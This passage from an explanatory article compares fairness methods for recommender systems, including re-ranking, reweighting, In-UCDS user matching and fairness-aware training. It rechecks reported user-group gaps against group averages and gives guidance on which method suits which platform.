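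The same re-ranker looks better in *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, which covers four recommenders, three datasets and two metrics. The re-ranker reduced the reported gap in all 24 comparisons, and reweighting with SDRO reduced it in 19. The paper's own method, In-UCDS, matches less active users with similar active ones, and its reported gap was smaller than the re-ranker's in 23 of the comparisons. The matching gives the model information about a user with little history, if the matched users really have similar tastes.

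However, the reported gaps don't match the differences between the group averages. For example, with probabilistic matrix factorisation on MovieLens, the reported NDCG gap under In-UCDS fell from 0.156 to 0.133, but the difference between the two groups' averages rose from 0.126 to 0.132. When the gaps are recalculated from the averages, the re-ranker reduces them in 19 of the 24 cases, and In-UCDS does better than the re-ranker in 18. The methods still rank in the same order, but the margins are less certain.

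Part of In-UCDS's improvement in fairness also came from making recommendations worse for active users. With a neural recommender on MovieLens, NDCG@10 rose from 0.537 to 0.576 for less active users but fell from 0.611 to 0.546 for active ones. Overall quality still rose because 95% of users are in the less active group.

The re-ranker may have done so much better here than in FADE's tests partly because this paper groups users by activity rather than by gender or clothing size. The paper also doesn't explain how the re-ranker identifies wanted items, so the re-ranker may have had information that Yoo and colleagues withheld.

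### Choosing a method

Re-ranking works well for exposure because it can move places in a list from one provider to another without new knowledge about users. It also suits a platform that can't retrain its model or often changes its fairness rule. Its main drawback is the extra computation for each list. In the PFA tests, CPFair and ElasticRank became slow on larger datasets, and FairRec, which guarantees each provider a minimum of exposure, didn't finish on RateBeer. PFA's adapter took only slightly longer than the base model, so it is a good option when the catalogue is large and the fairness rule stays the same long enough to justify training.

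For gaps between users, training has a clearer advantage because it can improve the scores themselves. Reweighting is the easiest method to add, and SDRO's results on Beauty suggest reweighting can come close to a smooth surrogate on exposure too. A smooth surrogate is worth the extra complexity if the developer needs to control a particular top-K metric. In-UCDS is a better fit if the disadvantaged users have too little history and the platform can find similar users with more.

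Policy gradients suit a site that already shows random lists. SPOFR or SOFaiR suits a site that needs fairness for every query and ranks a few dozen candidates at a time. LambdaFair is promising for ranking search results or applicants by their features, where boosted trees work well.

A platform can also combine methods, for example by training to narrow the gap between users and then re-ranking to even out exposure. Re-ranking may worsen one group's lists more than another's, so the developer should measure the gap between users again afterwards.
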